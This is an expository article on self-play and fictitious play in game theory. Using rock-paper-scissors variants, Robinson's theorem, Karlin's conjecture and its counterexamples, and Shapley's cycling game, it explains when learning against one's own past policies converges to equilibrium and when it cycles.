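# Does learning against one's own past policies reach equilibrium or cycle indefinitely?

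## The training loop and what counts as settling

Self-play trains a machine-learning system by having it compete against copies or earlier versions of itself. Programs trained this way have surpassed the best human players at chess and Go. Similar training occurs whenever a model learns from material that its predecessors helped to make. Developers train language models on comparisons between the models' own answers, refit prediction systems to data that earlier predictions have altered, and train models to reproduce outputs that the same models wrote. In each case, the learner's target changes as the learner changes. The process may settle, though not always where its designers intended, or it may cycle indefinitely. Game theorists have studied simple versions of the problem since 1951, when Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past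 play.

### Four parts of the loop

A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing actions or outputs. In a simple game, it is a probability for each action. The training loop turns old policies into new ones and has four parts.

Learning against one's own past policies requires a store of them. The store may hold only the latest policy or every policy so far, and some game-playing systems keep leagues of rivals. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) calls this store a "menagerie" and pairs it with a probability distribution for drawing opponents and a gating function that determines whether a new policy enters and which old ones drop out. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents the rule for drawing opponents as a matrix, in which each policy's row sets how it samples its opponents.

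The training loop also needs a rule for how the learner responds to an opponent drawn from the store of past policies. The learner may look for the policy that does best against that opponent, or take one small step that raises its score.

The score comes from the rules of a game, as in chess, or from some other feedback. In preference training, a human rater or a second model compares two outputs. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) sets each output's reward to the share of comparisons it wins against other outputs of the same model.

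Finally, someone has to choose which policy to use: the current policy, which is the latest version, or the time average, which is a mixture of all versions so far, each weighted by how long it was in play. The same run can succeed when judged by one of these policies and fail when judged by the other. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on game-solving methods, lists this choice among the details that distinguish self-play algorithms.

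*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) presents a system for training playable game characters. It argues that when a learner faces a live copy of itself, its objective shifts with every update. The system instead draws an opponent from a pool of saved checkpoints at the start of each episode, favoring recent ones, and holds that opponent fixed until the episode ends.

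### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors with one point for a win, the payoff matrix *A* lists what a player earns for each combination of actions. Its rows are the player's own actions and its columns are the opponent's.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also symmetric, because both players face the same table, so swapping seats flips the sign of every payoff (*A* = −*A*ᵀ). If the opponent's policy is *x*, a list of three probabilities, the product *Ax* lists the average earnings of rock, paper and scissors against it. A best response to *x* is a policy that earns the most against *x*, so it plays only actions with the largest entry in *Ax*.

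A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each a best response to the others. For two-player zero-sum games, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that an equilibrium exists and that the game has a single value, the average payoff a player can secure whatever the opponent does. If the game is symmetric, its value is zero. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, and its equilibrium policy plays each action with probability one third. An equilibrium policy is guaranteed to secure the value against every opponent only in two-player zero-sum games. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* warns that with more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, players who choose their policies from different equilibria can do arbitrarily badly.

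Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium, as the amount that a best-responding opponent wins against it beyond the value of the game. In a symmetric zero-sum game with payoff matrix *A*, the exploitability of a policy *x* is the largest entry of *Ax*. The duality gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) writes it, for policies *p* and *q*, as the largest entry of *Aq* minus the smallest entry of *A*ᵀ*p*. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. When both players of a symmetric zero-sum game use the same policy, the gap is twice that policy's exploitability.

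These are blunt, worst-case measures. In an example from the thesis, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

### Responding only to the latest version

Suppose the store holds just the latest policy, and the learner replaces it with a best response. The learner moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this three-step cycle indefinitely. Each version always beats its predecessor, so a developer who tracked only that win rate would see a win at every step. Yet the fourth version is identical to the first, and every version has exploitability 1, the worst possible in this game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes the same problem in trained agents as forgetting, where agents may lose the ability to play well against their own earlier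 versions.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) traces self-play's failure to an assumption of transitivity, that a policy which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds if every policy *v* has a rating *f*(*v*) and its margin over *w* is *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*), because an improvement against one opponent is then an improvement against all. Self-play suits games close to this type. If the chance of winning follows the rating difference along an S-shaped curve, as in chess ratings, a learner that has far outgrown a fixed opponent almost always wins and gets almost no signal from it, whereas its latest copy remains a match for it. The paper also proves that every game in the class it studies splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, though few games are purely one or the other. In the cyclic part,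 each policy's wins and losses cancel across the whole population.

If a sequence of best responses stops changing, it has reached an equilibrium, because the final policies are best responses to each other. But the sequence may never stop changing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that always picks the single best action never settles, because the only equilibrium is randomised.

Learning against past policies can fail to settle even without simultaneous moves. The thesis on game-solving gives a small perfect-information game, where both players see everything, in which the best-response loop runs forever and both the current policy and the average are highly exploitable. A best response has to be good only in positions that the opponent's last policy reaches, so it can defend the rest of the game badly, and the opponent's next policy can go there. *Reinforcement Learning*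 (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, but that claim needs a condition. Convergence does hold if each best response also plays optimally from positions that the last opponent never reached. A learner that trains only on positions its latest opponent visits is unlikely to meet that condition.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, calculated how common such cycles are among two-player games with random payoffs. Their players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move, until play reaches either a fixed point (an equilibrium without randomisation) or a cycle. With ten moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, where −1 would be zero-sum, only 2.7% of games have no cycle.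 In simulations of 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, the size of a game's cycles relative to its fixed points was a good predictor of how often six more sophisticated learning rules failed to converge (a weighted *R*² above 0.75 for every rule). It overestimates failures for fictitious play, which can reach randomised equilibria. Random games are also only a null model, and Pangallo and colleagues leave open the possibility that games people design may be atypical.

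### Why averaging the cycle is not enough

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the policy keeps cycling, but its time average is the equilibrium, which has zero exploitability. This works only because the stakes are equal, so the cycle spends a third of its time on each action.

Let rock's win over scissors pay 2, and leave the other wins at 1. The rock row of the matrix becomes 0, −1, 2 and the scissors row becomes −2, 1, 0. The result is one of the weighted rock-paper-scissors games that Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study. At an equilibrium that uses all three actions, each action must earn the value of the game, which is zero, so the equilibrium solves *Ax* = 0. Written out, with *r*, *p* and *s* for the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors:

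- rock earns −*p* + 2*s* = 0
- paper earns *r* − *s* = 0
- scissors earns −2*r* + *p* = 0

The probabilities must add to one, which gives rock 1/4, paper 1/2, and scissors 1/4. The higher prize for rock raises the share of paper, because an opponent has more reason to try rock and only paper beats it.

The size of the win doesn't change how the learner that responds only to its latest version plays. Rock is the best response to scissors whether the win is worth 1 or 100, so the learner repeats the same three-step cycle and still averages one third on each action. Against that average, rock earns (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3, paper earns 0 and scissors loses 1/3. The exploitability of the average therefore tends to 1/3, and running the loop longer does not bring it to zero. If rock's win is worth *w* instead of 2, with *w* at least 1, the exploitability tends to (*w* − 1)/3, which grows without limit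 as *w* increases.

| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability, all wins worth 1 | Exploitability, rock's win worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Always paper | 1 | 1 |
| Always scissors | 1 | 2 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (average of the cycle) | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The average fails because the learner responds to one unmixed policy at a time. Its best response depends on which action pays most but not on the margin, so averaging past policies cannot recover the sizes of the payoffs. A learner that responds to the accumulated past, as in fictitious play, adds up payoffs as it goes, so the payoff of 2 affects its choices.

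### Senses of settling

The strongest sense of settling is that the current policy converges, meaning that successive versions approach one policy and stay near it. This is convenient in practice because the last version is the one to use. Convergence does not by itself imply equilibrium, since a learner whose steps shrink too quickly also stops changing, whether or not it has reached an equilibrium.

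The time average can converge while the current policy keeps moving. Its limit need not be an equilibrium either, as the weighted game shows.

A vanishing duality gap means that the players' possible gains from changing policy shrink to zero. The claim is incomplete unless it specifies whether the gap is measured for the current policies or their averages. Even then, the policies may not settle on one equilibrium. The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game form a convex set, so there is either one or infinitely many. If there are infinitely many, play could drift among them while the gap stays at zero.

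Play that does not settle can be periodic, recurrent or chaotic. Periodic play repeats exactly after a fixed number of steps. Recurrent play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began but need not land on the same point. A hand that advances round a dial by an irrational fraction of a turn at each step moves this way. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, call recurrence "the flip side of convergence". In chaotic play, two runs that start almost identically diverge until they have no visible resemblance. Chaotic play can also be recurrent. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found fixed points, closed cycles and chaos among learners in randomly generated games. In games with many actions, the range of settings in which learning reached a stable fixed point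 shrank to nothing as the number of players grew.

In zero-sum games with fixed payoffs, the current policy often recurs while the average policy converges. But recurrence does not guarantee that the average converges. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) considers games whose payoffs change on a repeating schedule. Play still recurs in these games, but the average policies can fail to approach the equilibrium, even when it stays the same throughout.

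### One learner or two players

Most theorems about these loops concern two players who learn against each other, whereas self-play has a single learner and its own history. The two processes are the same in a symmetric zero-sum game if both players start from the same policy and use the same update rule. Suppose the game has payoff matrix *A* and the players currently use policies *p* and *q*. The first player's actions earn *Aq*, and the second player's earn −*A*ᵀ*p*, which equals *Ap* because *A* = −*A*ᵀ. If *p* = *q*, both players see the same payoffs and move to the same next policy, and the argument repeats at every later step. Swamy and colleagues use this induction to replace two competing models with one, which avoids the memory needed for a second model and the instability of adversarial training. They also extend it to randomised update rules.

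Games with distinct roles, such as White and Black in chess, fit the scheme if the program rearranges its input so that one policy can play either role. *Reinforcement Learning* describes self-play this way.

The equivalence holds only if both players break ties between equally good actions in the same way and start with the same action. If one player of ordinary rock-paper-scissors starts with rock and the other with paper, and each answers the other's latest action, the pair passes through rock–paper, scissors–paper, scissors–rock, paper–rock, paper–scissors and rock–scissors before returning to rock–paper. The period is now six, and the players win alternate rounds, whereas a single learner facing its current copy always ties.

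## Responding to the average of past play in zero-sum games

In fictitious play, each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, traces the method to a report George Brown wrote at the RAND Corporation in 1949, two years before the paper usually cited.

### The algorithm

Let *A* be the first player's payoff matrix. After *t* rounds, the count vector *x*ₜ lists how often the first player has chosen each action, and *y*ₜ does the same for the second player. Both start at zero. Write *e*ᵢ for the list that has a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. In each round:

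- The first player chooses an action *i* with the largest entry in *Ay*ₜ, and *x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *e*ᵢ.
- The second player chooses an action *j* with the smallest entry in *A*ᵀ*x*ₜ, and *y*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ + *e*ⱼ.

An action's entry in *Ay*ₜ is its score, the total it would have earned against everything the opponent has played so far. Dividing all the scores by *t* does not change which is largest, so the chosen action is a best response to the opponent's time average, *y*ₜ/*t*. The algorithm outputs the pair of averages. Each new action moves its player's average 1/(*t* + 1) of the way towards that action, so the averages move more and more slowly.

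The rule does not specify which action to choose when two tie for the best score, and this choice matters a great deal. It also does not specify whether players update in turn or simultaneously. Brown had them update in turn, but Berger found that later authors gradually adopted the simultaneous version above, mostly without mentioning Brown's version.

### Rock-paper-scissors in ever longer runs

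Because rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, one learner with one tally can represent both players. The table shows such a learner playing the ordinary version of the game, breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The exploitability of the average is the largest score divided by the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Action | Scores afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
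|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock, once | 0, 1, −1 | 1 |
| 2–4 | Paper, 3 times | −3, 1, 2 | 0.50 |
| 5–9 | Scissors, 5 times | 2, −4, 2 | 0.22 |
| 10–16 | Rock, 7 times | 2, 3, −5 | 0.19 |
| 17–25 | Paper, 9 times | −7, 3, 4 | 0.16 |
| 26–36 | Scissors, 11 times | 4, −8, 4 | 0.11 |

The actions still rotate in the same order, but each is now played in runs, whose lengths are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Wang (2025) states this pattern exactly in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. After 36 rounds, the three actions have been played 8, 12 and 16 times. After 900 rounds, the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the average has an exploitability of about 0.02. But the current policy is always a single action, with an exploitability of 1.

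The runs lengthen because the losing action falls further behind each time. When play switches from rock to paper, the scores of rock and paper are both close to some value *h*. The three scores always add up to zero, so the score of scissors is near −2*h*. Each round of paper raises the score of scissors by one and leaves paper's own score unchanged, so scissors takes about 3*h* rounds to catch up. Each switch raises *h* a little, which makes the next run longer.

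The same reasoning applies to fictitious play in the weighted game, where a win with rock is worth 2. In that game, rock's score plus twice paper's score plus scissors' score is always zero. Working through the three switches as before gives runs of about 4*h* rounds of paper, 2*h* of scissors and 2*h* of rock. These match the equilibrium proportions of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which the learner that responds only to its latest version never reached.

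The convergence rate is easier to calculate without ties, which Abernethy and colleagues remove by adding a setup action. The players choose it only in the first round, and it leaves the other scores slightly uneven. Phase *q* of play then consists of 3*q* + 5 rounds of rock, 3*q* + 6 of paper and 3*q* + 7 of scissors, for a total of 9*q* + 18, and raises the largest score by exactly 1. After *Q* phases, the largest score is therefore about *Q*, and the number of rounds *t* is about 9*Q*²/2. The duality gap of the average is twice the largest score divided by *t*, or about 4/(9*Q*). Since *Q* grows like √*t*, the gap shrinks like 1/√*t*, with a constant of about 0.94. With ties, the gap at the end of each scissors run is 4/(3√*t*), which is larger by a factor of √2, so the tie-breaking rule in this game affects the constant but not the exponent.

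To use the result, a player can sample actions from the average. Swenson, Kar and Xavier build this sampling into the learning in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*. In round *t* + 1, their players best-respond with probability 1/(*t* + 1)^*r*, where *r* is between 0 and 1/2, and otherwise sample from their own average, which counts only the best-response rounds. Best responses become rarer, but slowly enough that the average still converges to equilibrium, and so does the policy the players use.

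### Robinson's theorem

Brown conjectured that the method solves every finite two-player zero-sum game, and Robinson (1951) proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. The duality gap of the two players' average strategies tends to zero for any payoffs, first actions and choices at ties. The theorem covers both simultaneous and alternating moves, though Robinson remarked that alternating play seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

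The proof is by induction on the size of the game. For a target gap *ε*, the induction hypothesis is that in every smaller game, made by deleting rows or columns, fictitious play brings the duality gap below *ε*/2 within some number of rounds *t*\*. The proof divides the play of the full game into windows of *t*\* rounds and tracks the cumulative gap, which is the duality gap after *t* rounds multiplied by *t*.

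- If some action is never a best response during a window, play in that window matches fictitious play in a smaller game, and the cumulative gap grows by less than *εt*\*/2.
- If every action is a best response at some point in the window, no score can have strayed far from the others, and the cumulative gap is at most 4*at*\*, where *a* is the size of the largest payoff.

Together these bounds put the gap below *ε* once *t* reaches 8*at*\*/*ε*, so each additional action multiplies the time needed by a factor proportional to 1/*ε*. Reducing a game with *m* rows and *n* columns to one action per player takes *m* + *n* − 2 deletions, so the argument gives a gap of order *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)). Robinson did not state this rate, but it follows from the proof. It is very slow, with an exponent of −1/18 when each player has ten actions.

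### The argument in continuous time

A much shorter proof works if the players adjust continuously. Let *u* and *w* be the first and second players' averages, let *i* and *j* be their best responses, and move each average a fraction *η* of the way towards that player's best response. Suppose *i* and *j* are still best responses afterwards. The most the first player can earn against *w* changes from (*Aw*)ᵢ to (1 − *η*)(*Aw*)ᵢ + *ηA*ᵢⱼ. The least the second player can concede against *u* changes from (*A*ᵀ*u*)ⱼ to (1 − *η*)(*A*ᵀ*u*)ⱼ + *ηA*ᵢⱼ. The duality gap is the difference between these two quantities, so the *A*ᵢⱼ terms cancel and the gap is multiplied by exactly 1 − *η*. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) proves this as a lemma about a single step.

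In continuous time, the average moves at rate 1/*t*, so the gap *g* obeys d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/*t*, which gives *g* = *C*/*t* for some constant *C*. The gap keeps shrinking this way when a best response changes, because the old and new actions earn the same payoff at that instant. Harris (1998) established the 1/*t* rate in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*. Ewerhart and Valkanova (2016), in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, found the same rate for networks of two-player games whose payoffs sum to zero overall, regardless of the network's size.

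The discrete algorithm is slower than the continuous one, although Harris, according to Markakis and Santorinaios, claimed they would be equally fast. The step in round *t* + 1 is *η* = 1/(*t* + 1), so by the lemma the cumulative gap stays constant as long as the best responses stay the same. But a player who moves in whole rounds cannot switch exactly at a tie. The new action's score may already have passed the old one's by the time the player switches, and this overshoot stays in the cumulative gap. The gap after *t* rounds is the accumulated overshoot divided by *t*. In rock-paper-scissors, where the runs have lengths 1, 3, 5 and so on, *t* rounds contain about √*t* switches, which gives the rate in the table, √*t*/*t*. The speed of fictitious play in any other zero-sum game likewise depends on how often play switches and how much overshoot each switch adds.

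Markakis and Santorinaios avoid the problem by changing the step size. Their variant moves towards the best responses by the amount that most reduces the duality gap, subject to a small minimum step size. Without the minimum, it can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it may reach a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper, where paper and scissors tie as best responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper, the best step size is zero. With the minimum, the gap shrinks like 1/*t*, although the constant depends on the game.

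### How slow can it be?

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap of ordinary fictitious play shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. The conjecture was plausible because smoothed variants, which replace the deterministic best response with a randomised one, attain that rate, and simulations of fictitious play itself were repeatedly consistent with it.

The first counterexample came 55 years later and relied on ties. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) uses a game in which both players name one of *n* actions and the first player wins 1 if they match. The payoff matrix is the identity, the equilibrium is uniform, and ties are common. An adversary who can break each tie differently can hold the gap at order *t*^(−1/*n*). With three actions, the adversary first steers play until two of the first player's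 actions have equal scores. The players then play a slow two-action game inside the larger one until the second player's scores are equal again, and the procedure repeats. A four-action game contains slow three-action games in the same way.

Few real learners break ties to their own disadvantage, so Daskalakis and Pan distinguished two forms of Karlin's conjecture. The strong form, which they had refuted, allows any tie-breaking, while the weak form requires a consistent or random rule. When they simulated random tie-breaking on their counterexample and on games with random payoffs, play seemed to converge at the rate Karlin conjectured.

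The next result, from Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), supported the weak form, which they judged likely to be true in general. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, they proved that if each player breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the actions, the gap in the matching game shrinks like *t*^(−1/2), no faster and no slower. The upper bound holds for every diagonal matrix with positive entries. Play alternates between two kinds of phase. Each consecutive pair of phases adds at most a constant to the cumulative gap and lasts for a number of rounds at least equal to that gap, which gives the same square-root pattern as in rock-paper-scissors.

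Wang disproved Karlin's conjecture that the gap shrinks like *t*^(−1/2). In Wang's game, each player has ten actions and no tie occurs after the first round, yet the gap shrinks only like *t*^(−1/3). Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting scores. Play stays in one copy for a while and then moves to the next, and each copy undoes the lengthening of the runs in the others.

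Abernethy and Wibisono, two of those who had backed the weak form, then showed with Lazarsfeld that no single exponent, however small, gives a convergence rate that holds for all zero-sum games. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they construct a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like *t*^(−1/*k*), again with no ties after the first round. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and a computer has checked the proof in the formal language Lean.

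The next table shows how many rounds it takes to reduce the gap to 0.01 at each rate, with all constants set to 1.

| Rate | Where it applies | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| *t*^(−1) | Continuous time, every zero-sum game | 100 (units of time) |
| *t*^(−1/2) | Rock-paper-scissors; Karlin's conjecture | 10,000 |
| *t*^(−1/3) | Wang's game, 10 actions | 1 million |
| *t*^(−1/4) | Abernethy and colleagues, 20 actions | 100 million |
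| *t*^(−1/8) | Abernethy and colleagues, 76 actions | 10¹⁶ |
| *t*^(−1/10) | Matching game, 10 actions, adversarial ties | 10²⁰ |
| *t*^(−1/18) | Bound from Robinson's proof, 10 actions | 10³⁶ |

The constants can matter a lot at this scale. Wang's formulas for the elapsed time and the largest score imply that the ten-action game reaches a gap of 0.01 after between 100,000 and 125,000 rounds, well short of a million. The exponents are more useful for estimating how many more rounds a smaller gap requires. Making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds at *t*^(−1/2), 1,000 times as many at *t*^(−1/3) and 100 million times as many at *t*^(−1/8).

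Convergence can also be measured by how many rounds pass before any player chooses an equilibrium action, rather than by the size of the gap. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2010) shows that this number can be exponential in the size of the game's description. As Daskalakis and Pan point out, this does not contradict Karlin's rate, because payoffs can be close to the value of the game while players are still choosing non-equilibrium actions.

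### Rewinding the runs

Fictitious play converges in rock-paper-scissors only because the runs lengthen, and the slow games counteract this lengthening. If the runs were repeatedly shortened, switches would stay frequent and overshoot would accumulate faster. Players cannot erase their tallies, but their best responses depend only on the differences between scores. Restoring the differences from an earlier stage is therefore enough to shorten the runs, even though all the scores are now higher.

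To go from *t*^(−1/2) to *t*^(−1/3), Abernethy and colleagues add seven actions to rock-paper-scissors, one endpoint action and six reset actions. Stage *q* of the enlarged game then goes as follows.

1. The players run through phases *q* to 2*q* − 1 of rock-paper-scissors. This takes a number of rounds proportional to *q*² and raises the largest score by *q*.
2. The endpoint action becomes the best response for a single round.
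3. The reset actions take turns as best response, again for a number of rounds proportional to *q*². They move the rock, paper and scissors scores into the pattern that belongs to the start of phase *q* + 1.

Without the reset, the next stage would begin at phase 2*q*, where the runs are about twice as long. With the reset, the largest score after *Q* stages is about 1 + 2 + … + *Q*, or roughly *Q*²/2, and the number of rounds *t* is proportional to *Q*³. Their ratio is therefore proportional to 1/*Q*, or *t*^(−1/3). The same construction works on the enlarged game, with its stages treated as phases. Each repetition raises both powers by one, so the gap after *Q* stages remains proportional to 1/*Q*, while the number of rounds needed to complete them grows from *Q*³ to *Q*⁴ and beyond.

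Payoffs fixed before play begins must produce all of this, and the timing is the difficult part. The endpoint action earns the same as rock, except for 1 less against paper and 1 more against scissors. Each phase contains exactly one more round of scissors than of paper, so the endpoint action gains one point on rock per phase. If it starts the stage far enough behind, it takes the lead just as the last phase ends. The first three reset actions lower all the older scores and the last three raise them again, so that rock, paper and scissors approach their targets from below and cannot take over too early. Because the game is symmetric, the payoffs that let the reset actions move the older scores also determine how the reset scores drift during rock-paper-scissors play. Most of the proof goes into finding one set of payoffs that meets both requirements.

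With the setup action, the first enlarged game has 11 actions. Abernethy and colleagues also found a game with only seven actions that converges at a rate of *t*^(−1/3), so even small games can converge slowly.

Karlin's rate does hold in games with two actions per player, in the positive diagonal games when ties are broken in a fixed order, and, as Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved, in weighted rock-paper-scissors and its generalisations when both players start alike and share a tie-breaking rule. Nobody has a general description of the games where it holds. It is also unknown how slow the rate can get for a given number of actions *n* when there are no ties. The known examples have exponents of order 1/√*n*, whereas Robinson's bound would permit exponents of order 1/*n*. The slow games are intricate and purpose-built, and the simulations on random payoffs suggest that *t*^(−1/2) may be a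 fair guide to ordinary cases, but a developer who needs a guarantee has to measure the gap.

### Reaching the equilibrium set without settling in it

By Robinson's theorem, the averages approach the set of equilibria. If a game has only one equilibrium, they converge to it. If it has many, the theorem doesn't establish whether the averages converge to a single one, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that in some games they don't.

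Moon's simplest example gives the first player two actions and the second player three.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The second player can always limit the loss to 1/4, the value of the game, by choosing Right. The first player secures 1/4 by playing Top with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so all of those policies are equilibria.

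Suppose the first player's average is inside this range and Top currently has the better score. The second player's best response is Right, which gives the first player the same payoff for Top and Bottom. Top therefore keeps the better score, and the first player keeps choosing it until its share passes 3/4. The second player then switches to Middle, which gives Bottom the higher payoff. After a few rounds Bottom has the better score, the share of Top falls back into the range, and the second player returns to Right. The first player now chooses Bottom until the share of Top falls past 1/4, where the same thing happens in reverse. For the share of Top to fall from 3/4 to 1/4 through rounds of Bottom alone, the total number of rounds must triple. The sweeps between the two ends of the range continue forever, each lasting about twice as long as all the play before it.

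The average policy never stops moving, even though its duality gap goes to zero and it performs as well as an equilibrium policy in the limit. Moon proves that this happens under any tie-breaking rule if the first player's equilibrium policies fill a region of positive size, each of them uses every action, and play starts outside the region. In other games, the tie-breaking rule alone can keep an average moving. For example, if two actions always earn the same, the average will oscillate forever under a rule that favours one action until its share of past play reaches an upper limit, then favours the other until that share drops to a lower limit.

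Games with many equilibria are rare in the sense that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution give a unique equilibrium with probability one. But Moon notes that payoffs in applications often come from a structured set, such as the whole numbers, where ties between policies arise much more easily.

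## Games in which the average itself keeps cycling

In a zero-sum game, the averages in fictitious play always approach the set of equilibria, however slowly. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that this can fail in games that are not zero-sum. In his example, with only three actions per player, the averages circle the game's only equilibrium forever and stay well away from it.

### Shapley's game

The lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* present Shapley's example as a "gentle rock-paper-scissors" because the loser gets 0, the same as in a tie. The winner gets 1. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

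| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Paper | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Scissors | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third and earn 1/3 on average. The best responses are the same as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. If the first player starts with rock and the second with scissors, the second player is losing and eventually moves to paper. The first player is then losing and moves to scissors, and play cycles through six pairs of actions in this way. The winner never has a reason to move, so the players never tie.

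An action's score is the number of times the opponent has played the action it beats, so the switching times are easy to calculate. Let *n*ₖ be the length of run *k*, and suppose that during it the first player plays rock and the second plays paper. The run ends when the first player switches from rock to scissors.

1. At the end of run *k* − 4, the first player drops scissors for paper, so these two actions have equal scores.
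2. In run *k* − 3 the second player plays rock, and paper's score rises by *n*ₖ₋₃.
3. In run *k* − 2 the second player plays scissors, and rock's score rises until it equals paper's. Rock now leads scissors by *n*ₖ₋₃.
4. In run *k* − 1 the second player still plays scissors, which adds *n*ₖ₋₁ to rock's lead.
5. In run *k* the second player plays paper. Scissors gains one point per round, and the run ends when rock's lead is gone.

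Run *k* therefore lasts *n*ₖ = *n*ₖ₋₁ + *n*ₖ₋₃ rounds, and by symmetry the same rule applies to all the other runs. If each run is *r* times as long as the last, then *r*³ = *r*² + 1, so *r* is about 1.47. The table gives the run lengths when players switch as soon as a new action ties with the old one. In it, the rule holds from the sixth run onwards.

| First player – second player | Winner | Lap 1 | Lap 2 | Lap 3 |
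|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock – scissors | First | 1 | 10 | 101 |
| Rock – paper | Second | 1 | 15 | 148 |
| Scissors – paper | First | 2 | 22 | 217 |
| Scissors – rock | Second | 3 | 32 | 318 |
| Paper – rock | First | 5 | 47 | 466 |
| Paper – scissors | Second | 7 | 69 | 683 |

Runs also lengthen in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but only by a constant amount each time. The hundredth run makes up about 2% of the rounds played so far, so it hardly changes the average. In Shapley's game, every run, no matter how late, makes up about 32% of the rounds so far (1 − 1/*r*). Each action's share of a player's average rises to 59% and falls to 13% on every lap, and each lap is about ten times as long as the one before.

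Both players earn more on this cycle than the 1/3 per round they would earn at the equilibrium. They win alternate runs, so a player's average earnings approach *r*/(1 + *r*), or 0.59, at the end of each winning run and 1/(1 + *r*), or 0.41, at the end of each losing run. A player's total earnings never fall more than one point short of what the best single action would have earned. After two laps, for example, the first player has won 87 of 214 rounds, the same number that playing either rock or paper in every round would have won. The second player has won 127, one fewer than playing scissors in every round would have won. A developer who monitored only this shortfall per round, known as average regret, would see it approach zero while the averages kept cycling.

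Monderer and Sela (1997), in *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions*, prove without counting that play cannot converge. They use the fact that a player who switches actions must gain by the switch against the opponent's latest action, because only the latest round can have changed which action scores best. The cycle stays the same if the winner earns 3, the loser earns 2, and both earn 0 for a tie. Suppose the first player also has a fourth action that earns 1.8 against everything. If the second player's average were near the equilibrium, the other three actions would earn about 5/3 against it, so the fourth would be the best response. But on the cycle the first player always earns 2 or 3 and would never gain by switching to the fourth action. The first player therefore never plays it, which means that the second player's average never gets close to the equilibrium.

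The same argument applies when both players have such a fourth action and earn 4 each if they both choose it. This outcome is then the only equilibrium and the best result for both players, yet fictitious play that starts on the cycle never reaches it.

### Three players, and players who want to agree

Jordan's game, published in 1993, is a three-player version of matching pennies in which each player chooses heads or tails. The second player wins 1 by matching the first, the third wins 1 by matching the second, and the first wins 1 by differing from the third. A player who fails loses 1 (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026, *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*). At the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time and earns nothing on average.

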